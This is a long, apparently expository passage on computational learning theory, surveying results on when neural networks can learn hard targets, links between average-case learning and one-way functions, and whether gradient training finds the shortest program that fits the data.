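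Learning is easy when the inputs lie on a surface small enough for the training examples to cover. If every new input has a training example close by, the learner can copy that example's label, because a network of limited depth and moderate weights can't change its output much over a short distance. A surface that curves gently enough for its size is always small enough to cover. When Kiani and colleagues trained networks on inputs from a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples were enough for a low error, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. On the winding curve, training worked only when the surrounding space had few dimensions.

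Real images don't clearly belong in either group. Kiani and colleagues used a generative model to estimate the number of dimensions for three sets of images, each 28 pixels square. The estimates ranged from 66 (the digit 1) to 120 (the digit 2) for handwritten digits, and from 125 to 596 for types of clothing. Covering a surface takes roughly (1/ε)^d examples, where d is its dimension and ε is the spacing between examples. With 66 dimensions and a spacing of one tenth, that is about 10^66 examples, so networks that learn to read digits from tens of thousands of images can't be doing it by covering the surface. Kiani and colleagues place real data in a middle region where learning may be possible but nobody has proved it.

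### What would "natural" have to mean?

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) acknowledges the manifold result and replies that practical data usually meet the constraints because they occupy "only a small fraction of the theoretical input space". Practical data surely do occupy a small fraction, but so do ciphertexts. Unless someone specifies which fraction, the reply risks becoming circular, because "natural" could come to mean whatever networks turn out to learn.

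A few definitions are precise enough to support a proof. Danhofer and colleagues discuss staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with each input equal to 1 or −1. A learner can detect x₁ on its own, use it to find x₁x₂, and use that to find the last term. Without the first two terms, the function is a parity, and nothing guides the learner's search. Researchers have proved that a form of gradient descent learns staircase functions in polynomial time. A good version of the reply would rest on a result like this, but Danhofer and colleagues claim only that real problems may have this sort of structure. They list as an open question which compositional functions a learner can efficiently infer from data.

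*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that targets can be hard to learn without creating traps, which are settings of the parameters from which every small change makes things worse. The proof is for tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that is easier to analyse. These networks can compute parity, so the targets they can express include some that gradient descent can't learn efficiently. None of the targets they can express creates traps, as long as the weights are no larger than the function requires, so in these networks traps don't explain why some targets are harder than others. The obstacle to learning parity is a plateau around the half-learned solution, which gets exponentially flatter as the number of inputs grows. Furman and colleagues conclude that deep learning must exploit "some property of practical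 targets, not shared by worst-case targets", and leave open what it is.

### Failures that look like noise

The evidence that real tasks are easy also comes from a biased sample. People publish papers and build products around tasks on which some method makes progress. If a network trained on share prices or medical records makes no progress, its developers often conclude that the data contain too little signal and drop the task.

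Hard functions may be artificial, but the failure to find them in real data doesn't show that they are. By definition, no efficient algorithm can tell a pseudorandom function's labels from coin flips, so real data that followed such a rule would look random. Even the milder targets of Song and colleagues would seem to follow no rule to someone who didn't know their source, since the trained networks couldn't beat a constant guess.

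Measurements of how much structure data contain have the same problem. *Why Code, Why Now* cites work in which over 99 per cent of the information in images counted as unpredictable to an observer with limited computing time. Most of that is probably true randomness, such as camera noise. But a measure based on such an observer can't distinguish randomness from patterns that take too much computing time to find, and ordinary data certainly contain some of these patterns, such as the hashes in web pages.

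The bias matters less for recognising objects or translating sentences, because researchers wanted machines to do these things long before networks could. The networks' eventual success is evidence that such tasks are learnable. But people can do both, so researchers had good reason to expect that an efficient learner could too. Nobody knows how common unlearnable rules are among the tasks people can't do.

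### Learnable tasks and shortest rules

The reply is correct that the hardness theorems do not predict failure on any particular real task. The theorems concern large families of functions, and a real task involves only one, so this would be true even if real data resembled ciphertexts. To apply the theorems to a real task, someone would have to show that it is a typical member of a hard family, and nobody has shown this for photographs or prose.

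However, success on real tasks doesn't show that training favours the shortest rule that fits, which step 2 of the simplicity argument requires. Many rules may fit the same examples. If training can't find a short one but can easily find a longer one, it can score just as well with the longer one. Likewise, a model's ability to learn to play the coin game perfectly gives no reason to expect one goal over another.

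## Can a target be hard to learn when nobody designed it to be?

Some hard-to-learn targets come from random processes in which nobody scrambles anything on purpose. They are a more convincing reply to the objection that hard targets are artificial than pseudorandom functions are, because cryptographers designed the scrambling in a pseudorandom function, even when its key is random. A neural network with random weights is perhaps the most natural candidate, and it is hard to learn in some settings and easy in others.

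### Coin flips instead of an opponent

The usual definition of learning treats the target and the inputs as if an opponent had studied the learner and then chosen both. Average-case theory replaces the opponent with a sampler, an efficient randomized program that outputs a target function f. An efficient source then supplies inputs x, and the learner sees pairs (x, f(x)). Learning is hard on average if every efficient learner falls short of a stated accuracy on a substantial share of the targets the sampler produces.

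The sampler doesn't change in response to the learner, and whoever builds the learner may read the sampler's code but not see its coin flips. The sampler has to be efficient because a slow one could do the opponent's work, searching for billions of years for targets that defeat learners and then choosing among them at random.

### Noisy parity

The best-known example needs only a random string and some mistakes. Take a hidden string of four bits, 1011. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of the input's 1s fall in positions where the hidden string also has a 1. Here are four inputs with their true labels, and again with one label wrong:

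| Input | True label | Label with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 |

With the true labels, the hidden string is easy to find. The first row gives its first bit, which is 1. In the second row, the first two bits add up to an odd number, so the second bit is 0. The third row then gives 1 for the third bit, and the last row gives 1 for the fourth. With the mistake, the same steps give 0100, which is wrong in every position because each step passes the error on to the next.

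With four bits, a learner can try all 16 strings and keep the one that fits best. If the hidden string instead has 1,000 random bits and one label in ten is wrong, a learner that relies on 1,000 examples all having correct labels will succeed about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts. Adding examples together, which is how the learner isolates single bits, makes the noise worse. The sum of k labels is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8^k. This probability is 82 per cent for two labels and 55 per cent for ten, and for a hundred it exceeds one half by only about one part in ten billion.

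The data still identify the true string. Given 4,000 examples, it agrees with about 3,600 labels, and almost certainly no other string agrees with even 3,400. An ideal learner would therefore soon predict as well as the noise allows, but every obvious efficient method fails. In *Fast Cryptographic Primitives and Circular-Secure Encryption Based on Hard Learning Problems*, Applebaum, Cash and colleagues call learning a linear function with errors "a seemingly hard problem" and build encryption systems on it. As with other cryptographic assumptions, the evidence for its hardness is that attempts to solve it efficiently have failed.

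This target is hard to learn even though no one hides anything. The rule is to add up some of the bits, coin flips decide which ones, and the noise could be ordinary measurement error. But the rule is hard only because it involves so many bits. If just three of the 1,000 mattered, a learner could test all 166 million combinations, although gradient training can struggle with parities even when they are sparse and free of noise. A random string picks out about 500 bits, and changing any one of them reverses the label. Few things that people want to predict are that sensitive to so many inputs.

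In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) turn local pseudorandom generators into a learning problem that needs neither noise nor long sums. Each example lists a few random positions in a hidden string and the result of applying a fixed rule to the bits there. One candidate rule combines the parity of some of those bits with the majority vote of the rest. If the hidden string has n bits and the learner sees n² examples, the conjecture they cite requires at least 10 bits in the parity and more than 72 in the vote. From the more general assumption that some rule of this kind gives a pseudorandom generator, they show that three-layer networks are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi later extended this result to networks with perturbed weights. Researchers chose the rule with security in mind, so this example is more artificial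 than noisy parity.

### From hard learning problems to cryptography

By the early 1990s, nearly all the strong negative results about learning had come from cryptography. In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993), Blum, Furst and colleagues did the reverse, building one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and private-key encryption from the assumption that certain learning problems are hard. They had to modify the standard definition of learning, because a cipher's users must be able to generate hard cases themselves, and knowing that a hard target exists isn't enough for that.

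The central idea is that generating a training set is itself a computation, and someone can try to run it backwards:

1. Let g be the function that takes the coin flips behind the target and the inputs, and returns the finished list of labelled examples. It is easy to compute because the sampler and the source are efficient.
2. Suppose that one-way functions don't exist. Then some efficient algorithm can invert g on most outputs. Given a training set, it finds coin flips that would have produced it.
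3. Those coin flips specify a target that fits every example. It may not be the original target.
4. If there are enough examples, any target that fits them all is probably accurate. Suppose that 1,000 coin flips determine the target and that the learner sees 7,000 examples. The chance that any target with an error rate above 10 per cent fits them all is less than one in 10^19.

So if learning from such samplers is hard on average, one-way functions exist. The converse was already known, because one-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which are hard to learn on average. The two assumptions are therefore equivalent.

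Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) point out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that the 1993 result applies only when the target is chosen independently of the source of inputs. Real data often don't meet this condition. For example, doctors order different tests for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the inputs depend on something close to the label.

### Extrapolation or cryptography

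Blum and colleagues were developing an idea from Impagliazzo and Levin (1990). *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* argued that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Impagliazzo and Levin preferred "extrapolation" to "learning", which they thought had distracting psychological connotations. They had in mind Solomonoff's predictor with a time limit.

Suppose a universal computer runs on random bits and stops after T steps, and let M_T(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. As in Solomonoff's theory, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then M_T(x1)/M_T(x). But M_T(x) is hard to estimate. If only one random program in 2^300 prints x, no feasible amount of sampling is likely to find one.

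Impagliazzo and Levin estimate this probability indirectly. They choose a random rule that expands short codes into full-length programs, then look for the shortest code whose program prints x. Suppose one program in 2^20 prints x. There are 1,024 ten-bit codes, so the chance that any of them works is about one in a thousand. There are 33 million 25-bit codes, and about 32 of them should work. The shortest working code will therefore have about 20 bits, and its length measures how rare such programs are. For at least two-thirds of the random rules, the estimate is correct to within three bits.

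Searching for that code by brute force would take far too long when the programs are rare. But computing the output from a rule and a code is easy, so finding the code means inverting an easily computed function. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can invert it for most strings that efficient processes generate, and the time-limited predictor becomes practical. If they do exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and no efficient predictor can be universal.

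Functions might be easy to invert at some input lengths and hard at others. Impagliazzo and Levin therefore state the trade-off separately for each range of lengths: a given level of technology allows either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both. They left the proof details for a final version of the paper.

### What Hirahara and Nanashima proved

In a 2023 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima give what they call the first written proof of the central proposition. They also define universal extrapolation exactly and derive learning algorithms from it. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a possible world in which many problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, so neither fast algorithms for those problems nor cryptography is available. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming it "Learnabilica" because learning would be easy there.

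They prove that several learning tasks are equivalent on average. In the least demanding task, the learner only has to do slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs, may ask for the label of any input, and knows the sampler in advance. In the most demanding, it has to predict nearly as well as the best possible rule from noisy examples, without knowing the sampler, even if inputs and target depend on each other. If efficient learners can do the first task for every efficient sampler, they can also do the second, and both are possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. (Here "one-way" means hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.) The independence condition from 1993 is therefore unnecessary.

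The theorem also indicates that the targets that would stay hard in a world without one-way functions are those with high computational depth, because the learner's running time grows exponentially with depth. A target's depth is roughly how much longer its description becomes when the program has to run quickly, so a deep target has a short description that takes very long to run. Efficient processes hardly ever produce such targets. Within t steps, the probability of producing one with a depth above k is at most t/2^k, up to a constant factor. For a billion steps and a depth of 60 bits, that is about one in a billion. If an efficient computer could simulate the process that produces real targets, most of those targets would be learnable in a world without one-way functions.

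*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) requires the predictor to work for every efficient source with a short enough description, including the deep ones. This needs the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can estimate how far any string can be compressed if decompression has to be fast. Under this assumption, the predictor runs in polynomial time, and the number of observations it needs grows in proportion to the length of the source's description.

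The 2025 paper also contains a result that needs no unproven assumption and applies to one source at a time. Hirahara and Nanashima consider cutting a long sequence into blocks and compressing each block with the help of all the earlier ones. They prove that an efficient algorithm can predict the sequence's next bits, to any constant accuracy, if and only if fast programs can compress the sequence this way almost down to its entropy, the amount of true randomness in it. They also describe a single algorithm that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does, though its hidden constants may make it too slow to use.

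In principle, comparing a real data set's entropy with how far known methods can compress it would show whether the data is noisy or hard to learn. But nobody knows the entropy of English text or of human decisions, so when such data compresses poorly, either explanation is possible.

The equivalence implies that if one-way functions exist, some efficient sampler produces hard targets. It doesn't imply that any particular sampler does, so the dispute about artificial functions remains open, and researchers have to study plausible samplers one by one.

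### Random weights, chosen inputs

Nobody designs the function that an untrained neural network computes, because its weights are random. Some researchers have used experiments and theorems to study whether a second network, or any other efficient learner, could recover that function from examples.

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn from a bell curve, a uniform distribution or two equally likely values. Under the same assumption about random logic problems that Shamir used, they proved that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks on every distribution of inputs. Unlike Shamir's result, theirs covers all efficient algorithms.

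Their proof makes a hard-to-learn network look like a random one. In a simplified version, the hard network's weights are all 1 or −1, and the proof multiplies each weight by a random number and divides the corresponding input by the same number. A weight of −1 and an input of 6 might become a weight of −2 and an input of 3. The product is −6 in both cases, so the labels don't change. If the random numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, the new weights look the same whether the original was 1 or −1. A learner that could handle random weights with these inputs could therefore learn the hard network too.

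This shows that no property shared by, say, 90 per cent of random networks is enough to make learning easy on all inputs. But the proof still relies on an adversary, because in the definition that Daniely and Vardi use, the weights are chosen at random and an adversary then picks the source of inputs. The adversary must take the weights into account, since the inputs have been divided by the same numbers that went into the weights.

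Their 2021 paper does the reverse, with ordinary inputs and specially constructed networks. They note that its results do not imply the one about random weights. In each paper, either the inputs or the networks are still designed.

### Random weights on inputs fixed in advance

The result changes if the source of inputs is fixed before the weights are drawn. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi had asked whether fully random networks are learnable in an earlier paper on networks with slightly perturbed weights. Their *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) proves that random networks are learnable for any constant number of layers and any constant accuracy. The layers must be wide enough, the inputs must lie on a sphere, and the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must not change too steeply.

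Replacing every activation function with a polynomial that approximates it turns the whole network into a polynomial whose degree doesn't grow with the network's size. Efficient algorithms, including ordinary gradient descent on a neural network, can learn such polynomials. When the weights are random, the approximation errors stay small from one layer to the next, so the polynomial is close to the network on typical inputs.

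The two theorems about random weights are compatible because an approximation that is accurate on typical inputs can still fail on unusual ones. An adversary who knows the weights can choose all the inputs from those on which the approximation fails, but one who must commit to a source of inputs before knowing the weights can't tell which inputs those will be.

The word "almost" in the title matters because the running time is a power of the network's size, and the exponent grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks. For a two-layer network, an activation function with a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the exponent in the general bound is about 1.25 million, up to a constant factor. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by 4 with two layers and by 256 with three. For some smooth activation functions the bound is much lower, and the true running time may be lower than any of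 these bounds. But Daniely and colleagues say it is an open problem to find an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the network's size and the accuracy, even for a network with just two hidden neurons of the common ReLU type.

### Depth and scrambling

Adding layers can make random networks hard to learn on ordinary inputs as well. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) considered networks in which each neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum, 1 or −1. They measured how similar two inputs remain as they pass through the layers, with 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. If the similarity is c before a layer, the expected similarity after it is (2/π) arcsin c. A similarity of 0.5 therefore falls to about 0.33, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09 over the first four layers. Each later layer removes about a third of what is left,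 so after enough layers two similar inputs are no more alike than two random ones.

Deep random sign networks are hard to learn because they can give similar inputs nearly unrelated labels, and learners rely on similar inputs having related labels. Das and colleagues prove that the advantage over guessing that statistical query algorithms can achieve shrinks exponentially with the network's depth. Once depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs to the network, no such algorithm can learn it efficiently. Shallow sign networks are at least partly predictable, since a simple linear rule has a correlation with the network of about 0.5 at three layers, which falls to 0.01 at twenty, by the paper's formula.

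They tested this with target networks of 2 to 20 layers, each 50 neurons wide and with 512 inputs. They used each target to label 10 million random inputs, then trained networks with the same type of architecture on these examples, using the usual aids to training and tuning the settings. They measured success by AUC, a score that is 1 when all positive examples are ranked above all negative ones and 0.5 for random guessing. The score was near 1 for shallow targets and fell to 0.5 for deep ones. With smooth sigmoid activation functions, it was still 0.95 at 11 layers, then dropped abruptly to 0.5. Making the trained networks deeper or wider than the targets made no significant difference.

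The proof covers only the sign function, but the experiments include ReLU and sigmoid networks. Das and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks scramble their inputs in the same way. However, the failure of 2019 training methods in these experiments doesn't rule out success with better ones. Das and colleagues also ask whether deep random networks are hard to learn in the cryptographic sense, meaning hard for every efficient algorithm. They find that small sets of outputs look nearly independent, which suggests such hardness but doesn't prove it.

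The table compares the three theorems about random weights.

| | Daniely and Vardi, 2020 | Das and colleagues | Daniely and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Hard for all efficient algorithms, if certain random logic problems are hard | Hard for statistical query algorithms | Learnable in polynomial time |
| Depth | Two layers | More than logarithmic in the number of inputs | Any constant number of layers |
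| Activation | ReLU, with the final output clipped to between 0 and 1 | Sign | Any function that is not too steep |
| Inputs | An adversary chooses the source after seeing the weights | Random strings of 1s and −1s | Any source on a sphere, fixed before the weights |
| Accuracy | A mean squared error of 0.1 is out of reach | Anything noticeably better than guessing is out of reach | Any constant error is achievable, at a cost that rises steeply as the error shrinks |

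The theorems don't conflict, because each column describes a different problem. The positive result also weakens as networks get deeper, which fits the negative result about depth. With ten layers, the exponent in its general bound on running time is itself a number in the hundreds or thousands raised to the power of 4,608. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether random networks are still learnable when depth grows with the size of the network.

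### Which distribution do real objectives come from?

If the usual assumptions hold, a function can be hard to learn even when no adversary picked it. A noisy parity problem takes only a random string and some errors to create, and deep random networks seem to become unlearnable in practice. But each of these results applies to a particular distribution, and small changes can reverse it. Parity becomes easy without noise or with only three relevant bits, and two-layer random networks become roughly learnable when the inputs are fixed before the network is drawn.

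To apply an average-case theorem to a real objective, such as answering questions in a way people find helpful, someone would have to describe a process that plausibly generates such objectives and show that learners fail on a substantial share of the objectives it generates. Nobody has done this, as with photographs and prose.

How hard an objective is to learn depends partly on how the feedback reflects its details, so real objectives could contain a lot of arbitrary detail without being hard to learn. A learner can memorise a telephone directory, for example, because each entry gives its number directly. In noisy parity, every label combines about 500 hidden bits, so no single example provides useful information about any one of them. People judging an answer also combine many considerations, but a small change in one of them usually shifts the verdict a little or not at all. That looks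 more like a weighted sum than a parity, and efficient algorithms can often learn weighted sums. The comparison is informal, and it doesn't cover the parts of an objective that people's judgements never test.

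## Does training select the shortest description that fits the data?

Even when an objective is easy to learn, many different rules usually fit the training examples. The simplicity argument assumes that training ends up with the shortest of them, and this assumption runs together three claims:

- **The volume claim:** more of the possible parameter settings compute any given simple function than any given complicated one.
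- **The optimum claim:** the network with the best possible training score, including any penalty for large weights, is in effect a shortest program that fits the data.
- **The search claim:** gradient training reaches that network, or one nearly as good.

Good evidence supports the volume claim in small networks, and the optimum claim is now a theorem for one type of network. But both claims are about which networks exist, and gradient training might never find those networks.

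### How much of parameter space do simple functions fill?

Mingard and colleagues made the most direct measurements, which they released in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, and published in January 2025. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so its outputs form a 128-bit string, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of samples that compute a function f estimates P(f), the network's prior probability of computing f before training.

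No algorithm can compute the true description length K in general, so Mingard and colleagues estimated it with a compression method that Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had used in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The method splits the 128-bit string into "words" and counts them. Repetitive strings need fewer words than irregular ones. P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is this estimate, so each extra bit of estimated length about halved the probability, as in the universal prior.

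The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, about as fast as the probability of each one falls. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. At high complexity, the probability is divided among an enormous number of functions, and the training data rule out nearly all of them, since a function unrelated to the target has only a one in 2^64 chance of matching 64 yes-or-no labels. At low complexity, a few functions share about the same total probability, so one that fits the data keeps a large share of it.

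Mingard and colleagues tested how much this balance matters by weakening the bias towards simple functions. They did this in networks with a certain activation function by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve. With the widest curve they tried, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was too little to offset the much larger number of complex functions. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made much worse predictions, which shows that a network can strongly favour simple functions and still overfit.

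They also predicted the complexity of the functions gradient training would find, using only the prior and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends. So in these small networks, training behaves roughly like picking a random network from those that fit. This is weaker than selecting the shortest rule, and 1,000 training runs on the same examples produced many different functions. With the stronger bias, the most common function was typically simpler than the target.

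These results only partly support the volume claim. A sample of 100 million networks can't directly measure probabilities much below one in 100 million (about 27 bits), so the figures for rarer functions are extrapolations. The theory behind the exponential curve also gives only an upper limit on P(f), which means that complicated functions must be rare but simple ones may be rare too.

The estimate of K matters even more, because for the functions in this dispute it is far from the true description length. The pseudorandom function has a 428-bit program, but it looks random to every efficient algorithm, including the compression method. Given the function's answers to a million inputs, the method would estimate its complexity at close to a million bits.

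### Simple by which measure?

Sterkenburg objects more generally, because any probability distribution can serve as a code. A function with probability 1/8 gets a three-bit description, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a ten-bit description. The functions to which a learner assigns the highest probability therefore have the shortest descriptions, whatever those functions are. Even a learner biased towards the rules people find most convoluted would favour simplicity by this measure. The claim that training favours simple functions therefore means little unless the measure of simplicity is specified.

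Sterkenburg concludes that treating the prior in the seven-bit experiments as a stand-in for Solomonoff's adds nothing useful. This objection doesn't invalidate the measurement, because the researchers chose the compression method independently of the networks, and the probabilities might not have followed it. But the objection does undermine any inference from how well a function compresses to how short its program is, and that inference is wrong for pseudorandom functions. The objection also applies to goals, since a goal that is short in English may not be short in the code that matches a network's bias.

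### Description length as a share of parameter space

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the participants in the 2024 dialogue about Solomonoff induction, tried to avoid the need for an outside measure. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a limited form of Solomonoff's theory for networks in three steps:

1. Give equal weight to every program of some fixed length, say 1,000 bits. A 300-bit program can carry 700 bits of padding that never affect its output, so at least 2^700 of the 2^1000 programs do the same thing. Together they have a share of at least 2^−300. Short programs thus get roughly the weight that the universal prior would give them, although nobody wrote in a preference for them.
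2. Stop any program that exceeds fixed limits on time and memory. The predictor is now computable. Its total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most the length of that program in bits.
3. Replace programs with parameter settings, and counting with volume. Suppose that a fraction 2^−300 of the parameter space gives nearly the same predictions as some good network, to within a tolerance of ε bits per example. Then the total error over n examples exceeds that network's by at most 300 + nε bits.

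In the last step, the "description length" of a network's behaviour measures how small a share of parameter space produces that behaviour. The bound also holds when new inputs are unlike the training inputs, because the matching settings must agree with the good network on all possible inputs. Most generalisation theory doesn't cover this case.

The derivation doesn't show that this measure agrees with program length. For them to agree, every short, fast program would have to fill a correspondingly large share of the parameter space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since even a family of polynomials counts as a "network" in the derivation. It might hold for networks that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected and left it open.

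The derivation also assumes Bayesian learning, which weighs every parameter setting at once. Gradient training can't match a Bayesian learner on pseudorandom functions, so the close agreement between the two in the seven-bit experiments can't extend to every target.

### The smallest network and the shortest program

Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that keep reducing the error stay large. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that in one type of network, the smallest possible weights correspond to the shortest program.

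The network is a looped transformer. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly while its working space grows, so it can run any program. It has constant precision, which means that every weight is a whole-number multiple of some fixed step δ and lies within a fixed range. Let N(f) be the smallest total of |weight/δ|^p in any such network that computes f, where p is at least 1. If every nonzero weight is δ or −δ, this total is just the number of nonzero weights. For all functions f that a program can compute on every input,

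N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) → ∞,

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof turns a network with N nonzero weights into a program by listing the position and value of each weight. A position takes about log₂ N bits and a value takes a constant number, so the program has about N log₂ N bits. The shortest program can't be longer than that, so its length sets a minimum for N.

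Conversely, we can turn an n-bit program into a network by placing about n/log₂ n nonzero weights in an otherwise empty square grid. A grid with roughly n/(log₂ n)² rows and columns allows enough arrangements to represent every n-bit program. A small circuit reads the grid, and a fixed part of the network runs the program stored there. Each nonzero weight stores about log₂ n bits through its position, which is why the theorem has a logarithm.

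The precise version of the optimum claim assumes that training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty on the weights. If the penalty has the right strength for the task, the network that minimises this sum compresses the data as well as the best program, up to a ratio that approaches 1 as tasks get more complex.

Musat emphasises that the result concerns only global optima, the networks with the best score, and leaves out training dynamics. The optimum could even be useless in practice. For example, a short program for perfect chess corresponds to a looped network with small weights, but that network would run for billions of years, so no training procedure could calculate its score. Ordinary transformers don't loop like this. For ordinary networks, Musat cites a result by Jacot that relates the weights to the size of the smallest circuit instead. Circuit size is a different kind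 of simplicity, because a long computation can need a large circuit even if its program is short.

The theorem, the strongest so far for the optimum claim, also doesn't extend from the single best network to all the networks that fit the data. The volume claim looks doubtful for the same architecture. Musat considered drawing the weights of ever larger looped networks independently at random. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. Neither case readily gives anything like the universal prior, and Musat thinks the full posterior, meaning the probabilities of all the networks after seeing the data, is unlikely to match Solomonoff's. These results are partial, and the first case might still produce a sensible prior over programs.

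### Training for a short description

A more direct test of the search claim is to train a network explicitly to be a short program. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed an objective for this. Imagine sending a set of labels Y to someone who already has the inputs X. The sender transmits a model h first, and then the labels in a code based on the model's predictions. The total length in bits is

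−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

where α(h) is the probability that the agreed code gives to the model, and p(Y | X, h) is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. Shaw and colleagues prove that with a suitable code for transformers, the smallest possible total gets within a constant of what the best program could achieve as the networks grow. They also constructed a smooth version of the objective that gradient descent can work with. It rewards weights that cluster tightly around a few values.

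They tested it on parity, here the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. If training failed, either the objective or the search could be the cause. To tell these apart, they also used a compiler to write a good solution directly into one network's weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
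|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled solution | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The general rule scored about 3,000 times better on the objective, but training from random weights never came close to it. The network instead learned a solution that fitted all the training sequences but took millions of bits to describe and did little better than guessing on sequences of other lengths.

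This is strong evidence that training may not find a good optimum even when one exists, but it doesn't show that finding one is impossible. A program for this kind of parity needs to remember only one bit as it reads the sequence, and no hardness theorem rules out learning it. Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause of the failure in a simpler case, a small network that only had to copy its input. During training, the code for the weights had collapsed to a single cluster, while their own solution used several narrow ones. A better optimiser might avoid this. Ordinary training, which does not directly minimise description length, might also fail for different reasons.

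### Furman's search problem

Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends the comparison with Solomonoff induction but treats the search as one of two main unsolved problems. One part of the problem is how training could favour short programs at all, since the usual error measure doesn't include program length and each step uses only local information. The other part is how the search could be fast enough. Even approximate Solomonoff induction takes exponential time, so if gradient descent does the same thing quickly, it must exploit something that nobody has yet identified.

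Furman's best example of a successful search is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The researchers trained it on about 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand training steps. By then the network had arranged the numbers around a circle and was adding them as angles, using trigonometric identities. Furman attributes the change to weight decay, because the memorised solution already fitted the training data.

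Here gradient training replaced a long description with a much shorter one, since a full table would need 12,769 separate answers. But the new description is not the shortest in most programming languages, where "add the numbers and take the remainder" is far shorter than a procedure with sines and cosines. The trigonometric method may be the shortest for this type of network, but nobody has shown that it is.

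Furman speculates that, in the general case, simple programs lie along direct downhill paths to more complex ones that share their parts, so training can build a program in stages without searching through every possibility. If he is right, this would explain why training often finds fairly simple programs, but training would favour programs that are easy to reach in stages. A very short program with no useful intermediate stages would still be out of reach. Furman also mentions research in which what a network learns early affects what it can learn later. The ideal Bayesian learner, by contrast, reaches the same final probabilities whatever the order of the examples.

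### How hard is it to find the shortest program?

A better optimiser may solve particular cases, but every optimiser has limits. In 1990 the computer scientist Ker-I Ko turned the search for a short program into a yes-or-no problem called MINLT. The input is a list of labelled examples, a time limit t and a size s. The task is to decide whether some program of size s labels every example correctly within t steps.

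More than thirty years later, Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), proved that this problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions. In other words, an efficient method for solving it would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The theorem covers approximate answers too. Given a size s and a description of a source of labelled n-bit inputs, it is NP-hard to tell these two cases apart:

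- Some polynomial-time program of size s always gives the correct label.
- Every program of size up to s·n^ε, even with unlimited running time, is correct with probability at most ½ + 2^(−n^(1−δ)), which is barely better than guessing.

Here δ can be any positive constant, and ε is 1 divided by a power of log log n. As n grows, ε slowly shrinks, but the factor n^ε still grows without limit. A training method that always found a fast program within this factor of the shortest could distinguish the two cases.

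The hard part of this problem is deciding whether one of the rules that fit the data has a much shorter description than the rest, rather than making predictions. In the first case, the short program computes a parity of selected input bits and the labels contain no noise, so linear algebra quickly finds a rule that fits, as Hirahara notes. Suppose a rule is a string of 1,000 bits and the examples narrow it down to 2^400 possibilities. These may all give identical answers on every input the source produces, in which case a learner can predict perfectly with any of them.

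This kind of hardness differs from that of pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict at all. The kind discussed here shows that good predictions are no evidence that a learner has found the shortest rule, even when a very short one exists.

### Estimating the shortest length on average

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so the difficult sources could be rare. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) proves an average-case version in which the program only has to be right most of the time. The learner sees examples but not the description of their source.

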